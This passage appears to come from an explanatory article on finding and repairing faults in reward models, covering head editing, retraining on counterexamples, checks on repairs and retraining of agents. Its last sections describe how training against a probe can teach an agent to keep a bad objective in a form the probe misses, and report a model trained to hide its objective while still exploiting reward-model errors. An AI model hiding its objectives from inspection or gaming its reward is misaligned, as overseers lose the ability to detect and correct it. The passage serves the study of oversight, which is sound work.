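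Another reason for caution is that GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed responses in both the training and test pairs for the targeted flaws. An edited head could do well partly by giving lower scores to GPT-5-mini's rewriting style, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models do respond to such styles. The improvement on RM-Bench is better evidence that the edit removed something more general, because RM-Bench is a separate test.

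### Retraining on counterexamples

Developers can also train a reward model not to reward an unwanted habit. He and colleagues built training data from the faults their explainer had suggested, such as padding or stating a precise level of confidence. They took ordinary human comparisons, left the preferred response unchanged, and had GPT-4o add one of the faults to the rejected response. After filtering out failed rewrites, they trained the reward model to prefer the unchanged response.

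Extra training may improve a model regardless of what the data contain, so they trained a second copy of each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on Liu and colleagues' test of flawed responses and on JudgeBench, a test of general ability.

| Reward model and test | Original | Ordinary data | Counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, flawed responses | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
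| FsfairX-LLaMA3, general ability | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, flawed responses | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, general ability | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, flawed responses | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, general ability | 70.7% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

Ordinary data alone produced between 60% and 71% of the improvement on flawed responses. If the counterexamples had not been compared with ordinary data, they would have seemed more than twice as effective as they were. They contributed a larger share of the improvement on a separate test of judging biases, where FsfairX-LLaMA3's score rose from 62.6% to 65.1% with ordinary data and to 70.4% with counterexamples.

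Head editing gave slightly better overall results on the two models that both studies repaired, about 78.8% for FsfairX-LLaMA3 and 80.5% for RM-Mistral-7B. But its directions were learned from the benchmark's own training pairs, while He and colleagues built their counterexamples from other data.

In this kind of data, the added fault is present only in rejected responses, so the model can reduce its training loss by penalizing the fault's outward signs wherever they appear. For example, a model trained on padded bad answers may penalize good answers for being long, and one trained on falsely precise answers may penalize honest statements of uncertainty. Developers could guard against this by adding the same feature to both responses in some pairs, so that only the quality of the answer determines which response is preferred.

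### Checking a repair

A repair can pass the test that developers designed it for and still fail where they use the reward. Fein and colleagues found an example when they compared their projection with a length correction that Huang and colleagues (a different group from the one in the robot study) had published in 2025. Huang's method adjusts scores to remove their correlation with length across a whole collection of responses, and it cut the average correlation from 0.316 to 0.037.

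But when a system picks the best of several answers, it compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose that for one prompt, a 100-word answer scores 2 and a 200-word answer scores 1. For another prompt, a 300-word answer scores 2.5 and a 400-word answer scores 1.5. Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero, yet the shorter answer to each prompt scores one point higher.

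Fein and colleagues measured the correlation within prompts, using 64 answers to each. Its average size was 0.10 before any repair, 0.12 after the older correction and 0.04 after their projection. Picking the best of 64 answers to maths problems gave a correct one 62.1% of the time before repair, 61.2% with the older correction and 62.8% with the projection. Developers of a repair therefore need to test it on new inputs that match how the reward will be used, and to test for the opposite fault.

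Picking from 64 answers is only mild optimization, so the next check is to train a policy on the repaired reward. In the earlier example, a habit starts in one reply in 100,000 and spreads to nearly every reply because it earns an extra 2.5 points. If a repair reduces that advantage to 1 point, the habit still appears in about 18% of replies after training. At 0.5 points, it appears in about one in 700. Removing 60% of a bias may therefore leave a conspicuous problem, while removing 80% may nearly solve it. Fein and colleagues didn't examine how far language models learn these biases during such training.

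The agent has to be retrained, because changing the reward does nothing to an agent that has already learned from it. The new agent may exploit a fault in the reward that no one had noticed, as Tien and colleagues' robots did with a penalty meant to keep them in familiar situations. It may also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agents did. The overseer therefore has to inspect both the repaired reward and the retrained agent, because findings about the old agent may no longer hold. Redirecting an agent by editing its activations, as researchers did in the maze, doesn't replace this check, because the edit may change what the agent perceives without changing its objective.

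Reusing the original probe can't show whether the repair worked. In the two-activation example, p · h′ is zero for every possible response, so a probe that reads length along p will always find no length information. Fein and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier on the repaired activations to tell long answers from short ones, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the score fell from 0.996 before the repair to 0.509 after it. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so this model also encodes length in directions that the repair missed.

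### Training against an inspection method

In Colognese's model of oversight, the overseer may feed what it finds into the training signal. For example, training could penalize the agent whenever a probe detects a bad objective. The agent can avoid the penalty by losing the objective, but the danger is that it can also avoid it by keeping the objective in a form the probe doesn't detect.

Suppose good behaviour earns 2 points and bad behaviour earns 3 because of a fault in the reward. The overseer adds a penalty of 2 whenever the probe detects the bad objective. Detected bad behaviour now earns 1, so good behaviour scores higher. But if the network can carry the same information in activations that the probe doesn't read, bad behaviour earns 3 again. Training strengthens whichever high-scoring solution it finds, honest or not. Afterwards the probe detects nothing in either case, so the overseer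 can no longer use it to spot the bad objective or to check whether the penalty worked.

Some of the experiments on planted objectives show this happening to a simpler inspection method, asking the model. The open model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained to hide its objective almost stopped admitting it but still exploited errors in reward models. Because the researchers trained for this result directly, it shows that a model can learn to pass an inspection without changing its objective, but not how often that would happen by accident. The length correction is a milder case, since it improved the statistic it was fitted to but left the problem in place. Neither experiment trained a network against a probe of its own activations. How easily a large model would evade such a probe probably depends on the probe and on how many other ways the model can represent the same thing.

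The overseer can reduce the risk by using an inspection only to decide which agents to discard, so that no training run is rewarded for evading it. Suppose 90% of runs produce a sound agent, 8% produce a bad one that the inspection catches, and 2% produce a bad one that it misses. If developers discard every flagged agent and train again from the start, the share of bad agents among those they keep falls from 10% to about 2.2%. But the inspection has already missed all the bad agents that remain, so repeating it would not catch them. The overseer needs a different method that played no part in training or selecting the agents.
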